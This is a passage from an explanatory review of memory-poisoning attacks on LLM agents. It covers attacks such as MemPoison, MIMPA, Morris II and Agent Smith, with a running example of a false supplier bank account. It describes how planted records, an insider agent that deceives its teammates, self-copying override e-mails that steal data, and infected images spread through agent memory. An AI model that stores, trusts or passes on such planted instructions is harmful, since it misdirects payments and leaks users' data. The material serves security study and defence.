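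Pulipaka and colleagues tested later effects separately by placing false memories among genuine ones and starting a new conversation without the original document. Testing separately let them measure later effects even in models that had rarely saved anything false. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. The table gives the results for memories about actions, with related tasks in the last two columns.

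| Model | Written by the assistant | Written by the memory manager | Retrieved later | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

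Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions, but it acted on most of those already in its memory. False preferences were easier to plant than false memories about actions. When the assistants saved memories themselves, they stored between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false preferences.

On unrelated tasks, the memory manager retrieved the false memories in only 3% to 18% of cases. Such an attack does little until a task involves the subject of the false memories, which makes it hard to notice.

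The 60% to 89% range in the last column is a share of successful injections according to ICML's listing of *Hidden in Memory*, but a share of retrieved memories, on related tasks only, according to the full paper's results. On related tasks, Pulipaka and colleagues report that the whole chain, from document to later behaviour, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0% to 66.0% for actions. On unrelated tasks, it succeeded in at most 5% of cases.

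The rates depend on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false preference in a set-up that imitated OpenAI's own product, but fewer in set-ups that imitated the Claude or Gemini products. The researchers also tried attacks by hand on live websites, and 24 of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so this result confirms that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't measure how often new attacks would succeed.

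### Four ways a record gets written

Dash and colleagues sort attacks through outside text by what makes the agent write. They identify four write channels:

- **Explicit instruction.** A text tells the agent to save something, and the agent stores it as told.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's instructions ask it to save whatever seems relevant, and it decides that the attacker's text qualifies.
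- **Compaction.** The context window fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses the history into memory.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure, or skill.

The invented company's intake agent uses the second channel when it records a supplier's new bank details.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two lie in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a statement came from. Two lie in the prompts: vague rules about what to save, and compaction prompts that treat all sources alike. The other five lie in the software:

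- Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and the store.
- Text from all sources shares one context.
- An outsider can bring on a compaction by supplying long text.
- Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own skills takes every run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step becomes more firmly established with use.

Dash and colleagues then built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases in six classes, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" is how often false content reached the memory store, whether or not it had any effect afterwards. A second rate measures how often the stored content influenced a later session.

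| Attack class | How it works | Stored: OpenClaw / Hermes | Later effect, if stored: OpenClaw / Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Outside text tells the agent to save a claim | 18% / 43% | 44% / 86% |
| Conditional command insertion | The command takes effect once the user gives a routine reply | 68% / 76% | 14% / 93% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repetition makes a claim seem important during compaction | 45% / 85% | 11% / 70% |
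| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement looks like a fact worth keeping | 8% / 65% | 6% / 42% |
| False precedent insertion | A text imitates the record of a past success | 32% / 73% | 12% / 35% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A harmful step becomes part of a saved skill | not applicable / 58% | not applicable / 62% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The Northgate e-mail is an example of policy-conformant fact injection, which rarely worked on OpenClaw but often worked on Hermes.

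Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and retrieves. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent decides to search. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in several ways at once, and nobody varied one setting while holding the others fixed. For e-mail, chat and web browsing, the benchmark also put the hostile text straight into the prompt, labelled as untrusted, so the agent did not have to fetch it.

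### Why extraction and rewriting stop crude attacks

AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM all work best when the store keeps the text as it arrived. In Mem0 and A-Mem, a language model selects and rewrites text before storing it. Wang and colleagues describe three ways this step defeats an attack that simply places a trigger next to a false claim. The model may drop the trigger as irrelevant. It may store the trigger and the claim as two records, so that a later query finds only the trigger. Or it may reword the trigger so that it no longer matches the query.

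With Mem0, about half of these simple attacks got both parts into the store, but none changed an answer. Wang and colleagues also adapted AgentPoison to work through conversation. The adapted attack succeeded on 43% to 72% of test questions when the store kept text word for word, and on at most 2% with Mem0. MINJA's success rate fell to between 3% and 14% with Mem0, partly because extraction broke up its chain of reasoning.

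Extraction was not designed as a defence, and it is an unreliable one because it removes text that looks odd or unimportant, whether or not the text is true. It can keep a supplier's new account number even if the number is false, because that is the kind of fact it is supposed to keep.

Wang and colleagues' attack, MemPoison, exploits this. It joins the trigger and the false claim in one coherent statement and makes the trigger look like a name, because models tend to copy names unchanged. It succeeded on 77% to 95% of triggered questions across the memory systems A-Mem, Mem0 and LangMem, each holding 2,000 genuine records. The trigger still has to appear in a later query, for example through a document that the user asks the agent to read.

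*ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attacks graph memory, which stores facts as labelled relations between entities. In this kind of memory, the invented company's true record would link Northgate Paper to 4417 through the relation "bank account". A false sentence has no effect if the software extracts no relation from it or attaches the relation to the wrong entity. *ShadowMerge* tries to make the software extract a relation with the same entity and label but a different value, such as 9032. The memory accepts both values, and if retrieval returns both, the model has to choose between them.

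Luo and colleagues report that their attack on Mem0's graph memory had an average success rate of 93.8% across three datasets, 50.3 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and one message, but must share a memory store with the victim and choose the target question in advance.

An attack's success can depend heavily on which model decides what to save. When Mem0 handled the writing and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, MemPoison succeeded 88% of the time. In Hermes, where Claude also decided what to save, it succeeded 12% of the time. The rate was 71% with GPT-5.4 in the same role and at least 96% with four other models. Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's result to its safety training, which is consistent with Claude Sonnet 4.6's low writing rates in *Hidden in Memory*. But the Hermes test planted a malicious medical recommendation,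 which a cautious model has a more obvious reason to refuse than a changed bank account.

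## How a planted record comes to be trusted by the team

A false record in the store does harm only if an agent later believes it. Agents argue with one another and often reject a teammate's wrong claim, but they can trust the same claim more when they retrieve it from memory as something the team already knows.

Suppose the reporting agent in the invented company is an insider. It helps the team reconcile Northgate's invoices for May, gets the totals right, and adds to its write-up that Northgate's account number ends in 9032 from June. Because the totals match, the software saves the whole exchange as a successful task. In July the payments agent retrieves this record while preparing the next payment. Only the totals were checked, but the account number is in the same record marked as a success.

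*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority. A record should have no more authority than the observation behind it, but rewriting can make a stranger's e-mail look like a user's past preference or a confirmed procedure. The record needs no suspicious wording, so the attack can survive a filter that removes injected instructions. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lists three ways a claim can gain authority: an agent summarises untrusted text in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several copies look like independent confirmation. In the Northgate case, every copy of the number 9032 comes from the same e-mail.

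*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares agent memory with two effects from human psychology. In source-monitoring failure, people confuse what they were told with what they saw. In the sleeper effect, a claim keeps its influence after people have forgotten that its source was unreliable.

### False successes in one agent's memory

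*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted false records of success in the memory of a single agent, DataInterpreter, which analyses data by writing and running code. The agent saves records of tasks that went well and reads similar ones as examples before it starts a new task. The attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary project documentation but contains code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store of 110 records. Of these, 100 describe sound practice, and ten describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data, but are labelled validated and safe.

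Srivastava and He then gave the agent 12 ordinary questions. It retrieved 48 records in total, and 23 of them were poisoned:

23 / 48 = 0.479

Poisoned records made up 9.1% of the store, so a random selection of 48 records would have included about four of them. The agent searched once by shared words and once by similar meaning, and read the top results of both searches, so a planted record had two chances to appear.

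Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only what it retrieved, not what it did next. They also wrote the questions and the records by hand, so the two may overlap more than they would in normal use. The attack requires an agent that runs code it finds in documents, and anyone who controls such code could do damage without involving memory.

### An insider that helps the team

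In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang describe an attack called MIMPA and test whether agents act on a false success. Three agents debate each question for two rounds. Each agent first answers alone, then reads the other two answers and gives a final one, and the majority wins. One of the three is an insider that can only take part in the discussion. It cannot write to the store, edit records or change the other agents' prompts.

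Each trial starts with an empty shared store and runs through ten ordinary questions before the target question. Ahn and Chang tried two memory designs. In the simpler one, the software saves a discussion word for word if the team's answer matches the answer key. Before each new question, it retrieves the three most similar discussions and shows them to all the agents.

The insider has the target question and the wrong answer it will push the team to give, but not the right answer. It picks the three earlier questions that most resemble the target and answers them correctly. To each answer it adds a note containing a false claim about the target question. The note applies only to the target question, so the current answer stays correct and the other agents have little reason to contest the note. When the target question arrives, the insider cites the stored note and urges the others to follow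 it.

The experiment used 100 target questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Pro has exam questions that require reasoning, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams. In the main runs, all agents used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. An attack counted as successful if the team answered the question correctly without the attack but gave the insider's wrong answer with it.

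### Storage, retrieval and influence

For the attack to work, the software must store at least one discussion that contains the note, retrieval must return such a discussion for the target question, and the team must then give the wrong answer. If each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step, the overall rate is their product:

success = storage × retrieval × influence

For MMLU-Pro and the simpler store this gives

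0.988 × 0.866 × 0.380 = 0.325

The percentages are based on small numbers of questions. Without an attack, the team answered 83 of the 100 correctly. Of those 83 cases, the note reached the store in 82, was retrieved in 71 and changed the answer in 27 (32.5%).

| Test | Memory | Storage | Retrieval | Influence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Simple store | 98.8% | 86.6% | 38.0% | 32.5% |
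| MMLU-Pro | G-Memory | 95.1% | 55.8% | 41.9% | 22.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Simple store | 100.0% | 96.4% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| TruthfulQA | G-Memory | 98.7% | 51.3% | 67.5% | 34.2% |
| MedMCQA | Simple store | 98.5% | 100.0% | 80.3% | 79.1% |
| MedMCQA | G-Memory | 94.7% | 58.3% | 71.4% | 39.5% |

The notes were almost always stored, because they rarely kept the team from answering the earlier questions correctly. On MMLU-Pro, the attack mostly failed at the last step. Ahn and Chang suggest that agents could work out many of these answers for themselves and so resist a false claim. The agents had less to check the claim against in the other two tests. On TruthfulQA, the attack cut the team's accuracy from 83% to 16%.

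G-Memory, the layered system for teams, reduced the attack's success on every test, mainly because it retrieved the poisoned discussions less often. If retrieval on TruthfulQA had stayed at 96.4%, G-Memory's other two rates would still have given a success rate of about 64%. Ahn and Chang attribute the reduction to how G-Memory selects and organises past experience. But G-Memory also showed the agents only one past discussion, compared with the simple store's three, so some of the reduction may reflect fewer places for a poisoned record.

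### The same claim, spoken or stored

Ahn and Chang then tested the two parts of the attack separately. In one version, the insider planted nothing and made the false claim only while the team discussed the target question. In another, the insider planted the note, but an honest agent replaced the insider for the target question.

| Model and memory | Test | Spoken only | Stored only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
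| GPT-5.4-nano, simple store | MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, simple store | TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, simple store | MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, G-Memory | TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemma4-31B, simple store | MMLU-Pro | 2.4% | 48.8% | 87.8% |
| Gemma4-31B, simple store | TruthfulQA | 2.1% | 50.0% | 92.6% |

On TruthfulQA with the simple store, the claim succeeded 18.1% of the time when the insider only said it, 60.2% when it was only in memory, and 79.5% with both. The 60.2% is striking because all three agents were honest, so at least two of them had to accept the false note for the claim to win the vote. An insider has a vote of its own and needs to convince only one other agent, so part of the rise to 79.5% may come from that vote rather than from persuasion.

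The spoken claim was also shorter than the stored note, without the parts that tied the note to the target question and limited its scope. This explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. When Ahn and Chang removed those parts from the stored note too, the full attack still succeeded on 56.6% of the TruthfulQA questions.

Agents sometimes followed the note even after finding the right answer. In one MMLU-Pro discussion, an honest agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the stored note matched the question.

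Storing a false claim in memory was not always more effective than speaking it. With G-Memory on TruthfulQA, the spoken claim was more effective, at 25.3% against 13.9% for the stored one. In the full attack, G-Memory returned a poisoned discussion only about half the time, and agents could not be misled by a record they never read.

The larger model, Gemma4-31B, was better at resisting a teammate but, in the full attack, worse at resisting poisoned memory. Ahn and Chang measured the average probability that its honest agents gave to the insider's answer across 255 questions from the three tests. With a poisoned store, it was already 0.61 in the first round, before the insider had said anything. In the second round, it rose to 0.86 if the insider pointed to the note and was 0.59 if no insider took part. When the insider made the claim without a stored note, it was 0.03. But Gemma ran with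 its reasoning mode off, while GPT-5.4-nano could reason a little before answering. The jump on MMLU-Pro, from 32.5% to 87.8%, may be due as much to that setting as to the model.

### Why agents believe the stored version

Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to provenance. They say the stored claim has become part of a past success instead of one agent's opinion. But stored and spoken claims also differed in other ways. All the agents read the stored note before their first answer, whereas they saw the spoken claim only after answering once. The note could also appear in up to three retrieved discussions, which the prompt introduced as verified successes. Testing the same notes without the success label would show how much the label matters, but Ahn and Chang do not report such a test.

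A rival explanation is that agents respond to how certain a claim sounds, whatever its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) supports this view with tests of Mem0 and LangMem, which both rewrite text before storing it. Both systems stored a planted, tentative claim about administrator rights as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Confident false records also made all three tested models refuse legitimate requests every time. Attributing the claim to an official system of record made no difference, but the rate was already 100% and could not have risen.

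The source does matter in other experiments. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), the same suggested answer changed models' judgements much more when the prompt attributed it to human experts than to friends or other language models. Confident wording cannot fully explain MIMPA either, because the simple store kept each discussion word for word and so made no claim sound more certain.

The two effects could reinforce each other in a system that summarises. In an experiment described by Lin and colleagues, agents' stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. If the intake agent reads that Northgate "may be changing banks" and stores only a new account number, the payments agent gets neither the warning nor any sign of where the number came from.

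### An auditor and a favourable test

Ahn and Chang also had a separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, audit the transcripts afterwards. For each target question, it read the three discussions that the insider had chosen for planting and the final one, without knowing whether the attack had worked, and scored each from 0 to 100 for suspicious behaviour. An attack now counted as successful only if none of the four scores was above 50. With the simple store, this lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 15.7% on MMLU-Pro, from 79.5% to 45.8% on TruthfulQA and from 79.1% to 67.2% on MedMCQA.

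These figures probably overstate the protection. The auditor did not block or delete anything, and a warning about the final discussion comes after the team has given its answer. To prevent the harm, the auditor would have to detect a planted note before then. It flagged at least one of the earlier discussions in 27.7% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 33.7% on TruthfulQA, but only 3.0% on MedMCQA, where spotting a false claim takes medical knowledge. Ahn and Chang give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many honest discussions a company would have to review.

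The attack also enjoyed favourable conditions. The insider knew the target question and the order of the tasks in advance, and the store never held more than ten discussions. Even if the insider had planted its notes in three of the ten at random, the chance that at least one was among the three most similar to the target would have been

1 − (7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 0.708

Choosing by similarity raised this to 96.0%. A team that has worked together for a year would have far more records, and many might resemble the target more closely. Working teams also seldom have an answer key for judging which discussions succeeded. Ahn and Chang ran each condition once, with 100 questions per test and a team of three, so small differences between the rates mean little. The large gap between spoken and stored claims is more convincing, because it appeared in all three tests and with both models when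 the team used the simple store.

### When an uploaded document becomes policy

An attacker can make a false record look like a team's own policy without help from an insider. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call semantic norm drift. The attacker uploads a single document to a team's shared store. It reads like a company policy but calls for something the real rules forbid, such as including customer numbers in reports to the board.

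Ahad and colleagues built a reporting team in which one agent looks up policies, another summarises the company's obligations and a third writes the report. The agents share a store with 90 genuine documents, and the software saves their outputs there after each session. The software doesn't record who supplied a document, so a false policy that someone uploads looks the same as one the company issued. The agents retrieve the false policy, treat it as a rule and comply. Ahad and colleagues call this sequence the "Trust Laundering Chain". Saved reports that follow the false rule can then reinforce it.

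Of the 70 documents tested, 65 passed two safety classifiers at every check and increased the share of outputs that contained the forbidden detail. With the main model, that share rose by an average of 69 percentage points as soon as the document was in the store. In 59 of the 65 cases, the agent cited the document as its authority in its written reasoning. Ten documents did not name the forbidden detail, and for five of them the agent inferred it from general language about procedures.

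The measured harm depends heavily on the method. A literal text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, while a measure based on a language model's judgment gave 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without stating it word for word. But a report that only alludes to an account number does less damage than one that prints it, so the higher figure may overstate the harm.

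The change was usually fast, although it is called "drift". Ahad and colleagues tested 14 of the most effective documents on four models over 20 simulated sessions. The safety score is based on the share of outputs without the forbidden detail. It had fallen to 19.3% of its starting level by the first check, after five sessions, and was the same after 20. In 57.1% of the document-model pairs, the agents adopted the false rule immediately.

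### Blaming the model for a false record

Ahad and colleagues argue that when forbidden customer numbers turn up in a report, the company will usually blame the model and retrain it. They call this mistake the "Misattribution Gap". The planted document stays in the store, so the problem returns and the company retrains again. Their example is illustrative, not a documented case.

Ahad and colleagues tested three published failure-tracing methods on 64 failures caused by planted documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the third classed every case as ambiguous. The paper's abstract says that "the attribution system" attributed every failure to the model, but only one of the three methods did. Ahad and colleagues expect that an organisation with ambiguous results would retrain the model anyway, but they did not test this.

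They also prove that no audit of the model alone can distinguish the two causes. For any series of session logs from a team with a poisoned store, a badly trained model with a clean store could have behaved in the same way. The proof treats a false policy as indistinguishable from harmless text because it looks legitimate and the classifiers call it safe. But the logs in the proof include the retrieved text, so an investigator who read them could ask the compliance department whether it had issued the document. The company could also remove the document and rerun the task to see whether the forbidden numbers disappear, which is the idea behind one of the countermeasures Ahad and colleagues propose.

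## How a poisoned record passes from one agent to another

Deleting a planted document from a shared store helps only if no agent has copied its contents elsewhere. In the invented company, the false account number 9032 can spread in four ways. It can be promoted to the shared store, inherited by a subagent (a helper that an agent creates for part of its work), sent in a message that the receiver summarises and stores, or read by another agent in a file or tool result.

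### Promotion to a shared store

9032 first reached the payments agent through promotion. Promotion exposes every agent that reads the shared store, including any that the company adds months later. Lin and colleagues call this spread from one user's memory to an organisation's "vertical", to distinguish it from "lateral" spread between agents.

The attack depends on the promotion rule. Record 9032 would pass a rule that promotes facts about suppliers, but not one that promotes only delivery dates. The two team attacks in the previous section did not test this step because they put the poisoned text straight into a shared store.

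### Inheritance by a new subagent

Suppose the payments agent has forty invoices to pay and creates a subagent for Northgate's. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes three options for what the software gives the subagent at the start: all of the parent's memory, a selected part, or none. If the software copies everything, the subagent starts with 9032 already in its context, without retrieving a record or receiving a message about it.

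Cai and colleagues examined three open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked whether the damage could spread. In OpenClaw, a subagent with its own lasting session received the parent's full context, including the chat history. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) the subagent's, then at the moment of creation, t₀,

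m(b) = m(a)

If every new subagent gets a copy of its parent's memory, a false item in the first agent's memory reaches all its subagents, and their subagents in turn. The copy also stays as it was when the subagent was created. If an employee corrects a false number in the payments agent's memory at ten o'clock, a subagent created at nine still has the false number.

Four trust boundaries failed in OpenClaw. The table shows how Cai and colleagues demonstrated each failure and what they concluded about the other two frameworks.

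| Boundary | Demonstration on OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent gets only the memory it needs | A subagent created to tell jokes about history followed a file-reading rule given only to the main agent | Subagents start from a prompt for their role, so they inherit only what the parent includes |
| Agents learn of later changes | The main agent recorded a file as safe although a subagent had changed it | Same weakness |
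| A subagent gets only the tools it needs | A subagent with an unrelated task ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login | No enforced limit, but harder to exploit, and Hermes asks the user to confirm critical commands |
| An agent can stop only its own subagents | One subagent stopped another that was tracking the price of Bitcoin | Does not apply, because subagents have no lasting sessions |

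Cai and colleagues reproduced the failures with models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the fault lies in the framework. The demonstrations show that these failures can happen, but the researchers give no success rates, so it is unclear how often they do. In the inheritance test, the researchers gave the main agent the rule themselves, so the test covers the copying but not the attack that would have to come before it. They call the inheritance "live" because the subagent reported the file's new contents after they changed the file. But a copied rule to read the file would have had the same result, and by their own definition the subagent's memory is a snapshot.

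Hermes does better here than in the tests by Dash and colleagues, where it was easier to poison than OpenClaw, so a framework can be easy to poison and still pass little to its subagents. Cai and colleagues attribute the safer behaviour of Hermes and Agent Zero mostly to missing features, and warn that new features could bring the same problems.

The paper proposes labelling each part of the parent's memory and copying only the parts that the subagent's role requires. That would have kept the file-reading rule from the joke-telling subagent, but a subagent that pays Northgate would still receive the false account number, 9032, because it needs the supplier's account number to do its job. The paper also proposes a shared log where the parent can revoke an item and subagents check each item before using it. This would help once someone discovered that the number was false.

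### A message that the receiver stores

Suppose the reporting agent asks the intake agent which account Northgate uses. The intake agent answers 9032, and the reporting agent saves a summary in its private store: "Northgate's account ends in 9032, confirmed by the intake agent." The word "confirmed" overstates the evidence, since the intake agent only repeated the number from an e-mail.

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether a false claim outlives the conversation in which an agent makes it. Five agents discussed one fact for three rounds in a chat room where all of them could read every message. Four were honest. The researchers altered the fifth agent's weights rather than its memory. They trained it to support its answers with detailed evidence, then edited one fact, for example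 so that it identified a baseball player as a footballer.

After each discussion, the software stored the conversation in 15 pieces, one per agent per round. Honest agents then answered questions with the most relevant pieces in their prompts, but without the original conversation. The table shows how often they gave the false answer for facts from CounterFact, one of the two datasets. The harmful versions replaced the false fact with an insulting or otherwise damaging one.

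| Model | False facts: after the chat | False facts: from ten stored pieces | Harmful versions: after the chat | Harmful versions: from ten stored pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.3% | 40.5% | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.4% | 40.4% | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% |

When asked directly, with no claim in the prompt, the models gave the ordinary false answers at most 1.5% of the time. Stored conversations misled honest agents about as often as the live discussion did, except when Vicuna was given harmful claims. On the other dataset, ordinary false facts misled agents 22.2% to 43.3% of the time after the chat and 26.0% to 31.5% from ten stored pieces.

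False claims were much more persuasive when evidence came with them. In a separate test on single agents, Vicuna accepted 47.7% of false answers when the prompt only stated them and 87.1% when it included evidence that Vicuna itself had invented. Honest agents also influenced the altered Vicuna agent, which gave the false answer 98.6% of the time on its own but 62.7% of the time after three rounds with them. Larger groups were harder to mislead. The false answer rate among honest Vicuna agents was 45.8% in groups of two, 42.3% in groups of five and 28.8% in groups of ten.

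The storage test favoured the attacker. The store held about 1,000 conversations, but only one concerned the fact in question, so no genuine record from another conversation competed with the false claim. A company that has paid Northgate for years would have many records of the true account. The software also stored the messages unchanged, whereas summaries might have dropped the false claim or made it sound more certain. The three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

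### E-mails that copy themselves

In the experiment by Ju and colleagues, the false claim spread between agents because it was convincing. Morris II, the attack in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), instead uses messages containing instructions for the receiving assistant to pass them on. It targets e-mail assistants that save incoming messages and retrieve related ones when they draft new mail.

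The hostile e-mail contains text meant to override the assistant's other instructions, an order to copy the e-mail's text into the assistant's output, and a harmful task. If the assistant retrieves this e-mail while drafting a message, the draft may contain a copy of the hostile text along with private details from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant then saves the copy, and the process can repeat. According to the abstract quoted in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024), the first version of the study tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA with text and images. The harmful tasks were sending spam and stealing personal data.

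*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the updated study, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. If each message went to a different assistant with the same weakness, an infected assistant would need to send more than five messages, on average, for the infection to grow. Most real recipients may have no such assistant, or have one that doesn't save mail automatically.

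The recipient does not have to click on anything, but the software must save, retrieve and process the e-mail automatically. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the experiment took place in a controlled setting and is not evidence of a worm spreading through public e-mail. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a later study of attacks that spread across agent platforms, also used controlled research environments.

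A false account number, which needs no such instruction, spreads more slowly, because an agent repeats it only when a task concerns Northgate.

### A file or tool result

Suppose the payments agent saves 9032 in the company's banking software as Northgate's account. A month later, another agent looks up Northgate's details there and receives the false number from a system it has good reason to trust. The number could also spread through a spreadsheet that the reporting agent exports and the payments agent opens. The spreadsheet cell probably has no provenance field, even if the original memory record had one.

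Lin and colleagues include tool data among the ways contamination spreads between agents. In attacks on coding assistants, a file can serve as both a memory and a message. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that used Git repositories (shared, versioned folders of code) to keep an attack in place and carry it from one assistant to another. The attack through MemoryTrap, the weakness in Claude Code, also began with a copied software project.

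Checking a file once is not enough if it can change afterwards. In the second demonstration in the table above, Cai and colleagues told the main agent to check whether a shared file contained the word "safe" and to record the result. A subagent then overwrote the file, but the file was still marked as verified in the main agent's record. Similarly, the payments agent could confirm a supplier list in the morning and rely on that check in the afternoon, after someone had changed Northgate's account number.

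### When an infection grows or dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied how poisoned images stored in memory spread through much larger groups of agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts text and images, and each had a memory album that held ten images by default. Each round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image.

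The researchers altered an image so that agents would choose it whatever they planned to discuss, and would then produce a particular harmful text. They put it in one agent's album and did nothing further. In a group of 256 agents with short, similar conversations, 14.1% produced the harmful text in round 8, 90.6% in round 16 and 99.2% in round 24. Neither ordinary text instructions nor instructions written on an image infected any agents.

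Gu and colleagues describe the spread with an equation of the kind used for infectious diseases:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here c is the share of agents that carry the image, and t is the number of rounds. β is the chance that a carrier who asks the question passes the image to a partner who doesn't have it. γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. α is the chance that a carrier shows the harmful behaviour, so αc is the share of all agents that show it.

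N agents form N/2 pairs per round. In each pair, the chance that a carrier asks and a non-carrier answers is c(1 − c), and the image then passes on with probability β. The expected number of new carriers is therefore Nβc(1 − c)/2. Dividing by N gives the first term of the equation, and the second term subtracts the carriers that lose the image.

When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and the equation becomes approximately

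dc/dt = (β/2 − γ)c

The infection grows if β is greater than 2γ and otherwise dies out. The factor is 2 because a carrier can lose the image in any round but passes it on only when it asks the question, which happens in half of its conversations.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents carry the image and β = 0.8. One round creates, on average,

10,000 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 2 = 39.6

new carriers. If γ = 0.1, 10 carriers lose the image and the total rises to about 130. If γ = 0.5, 50 lose it and the total falls to about 90. In the growing case, the share of carriers eventually settles at

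1 − 2γ/β = 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75

With α = 0.95, about 71% of agents would then show the harmful behaviour in any round.

The growth is exponential at first, so a larger population delays the infection only slightly. With β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In Gu and colleagues' simulation of a million agents, almost all were infected before round 32. According to the paper's abstract, an image in one agent's memory is enough, but the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By the equation, starting with one carrier would have added about 14 rounds even with β = 1 and γ = 0, a small delay that the run did not test.

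Album size affected the spread in two opposing ways. Each album dropped its oldest image when it was full, so small albums lost the harmful image sooner. With one version of the image, 53.8% of agents produced the harmful text in round 16 when albums held two images, 88.3% when they held six and 78.1% when they held ten. Gu and colleagues suggest that the harmless images in the largest albums made the harmful one less likely to be chosen. In some failed attacks, the image spread quickly but agents rarely produced the exact harmful text.

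### Why a task team is different

Random pairing describes a crowd better than a task team, where the same agents exchange the same kinds of information every day and some never communicate directly. In a shared store, one write exposes every reader, so there may be no gradual growth for the equation to describe. The equation also relies on averages over a large population, but in a team of three, a single failed transfer may end the spread.

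The agents in the main simulations were also much more alike than a typical team. They had different roles and albums, but used the same model and retrieval software, and the researchers designed the image using chat records from similar agents. In a further test, half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on another model, InstructBLIP. Nearly all became infected, but the researchers had designed that image for both models. An attacker who does not know which models a team uses has a harder task.

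A false business record also has no single fixed value of β, because its chance of retrieval depends on the agent's task. The record about Northgate has a good chance of being retrieved when an agent pays Northgate, and hardly any when the agent writes about office furniture. The image, by contrast, was meant to be retrieved in every conversation.

Recovery also differs, because an album of ten images soon drops an old one, while many memory systems keep records until someone deletes them. If nothing is removed, γ is zero, and the equation predicts that the false record will eventually infect every agent, even if β is small. In practice, β may fall as new records push the false one out of the search results. It may also rise if agents keep storing new copies, as a later section explains.

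The share of infected agents is a poor measure of harm in a small team, because the harm depends on which agent holds the false record. One agent in three is infected whether 9032 reaches only the reporting agent or only the payments agent, but in the first case the monthly summary is wrong, while in the second the company's money goes to the attacker.

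## How agents are deceived about whom they are dealing with

Identity deception means making an agent believe that a person or another agent is someone else, or has authority they lack. Suppose an outsider wants a list of what the invented company pays its suppliers, which the reporting agent would send to the finance director, Helen Marsh. The outsider can pose as Marsh, pose as another agent, or plant a false record in which Marsh seems to give permission.

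### Four kinds of evidence in one prompt

An agent can judge who is writing from four kinds of evidence:

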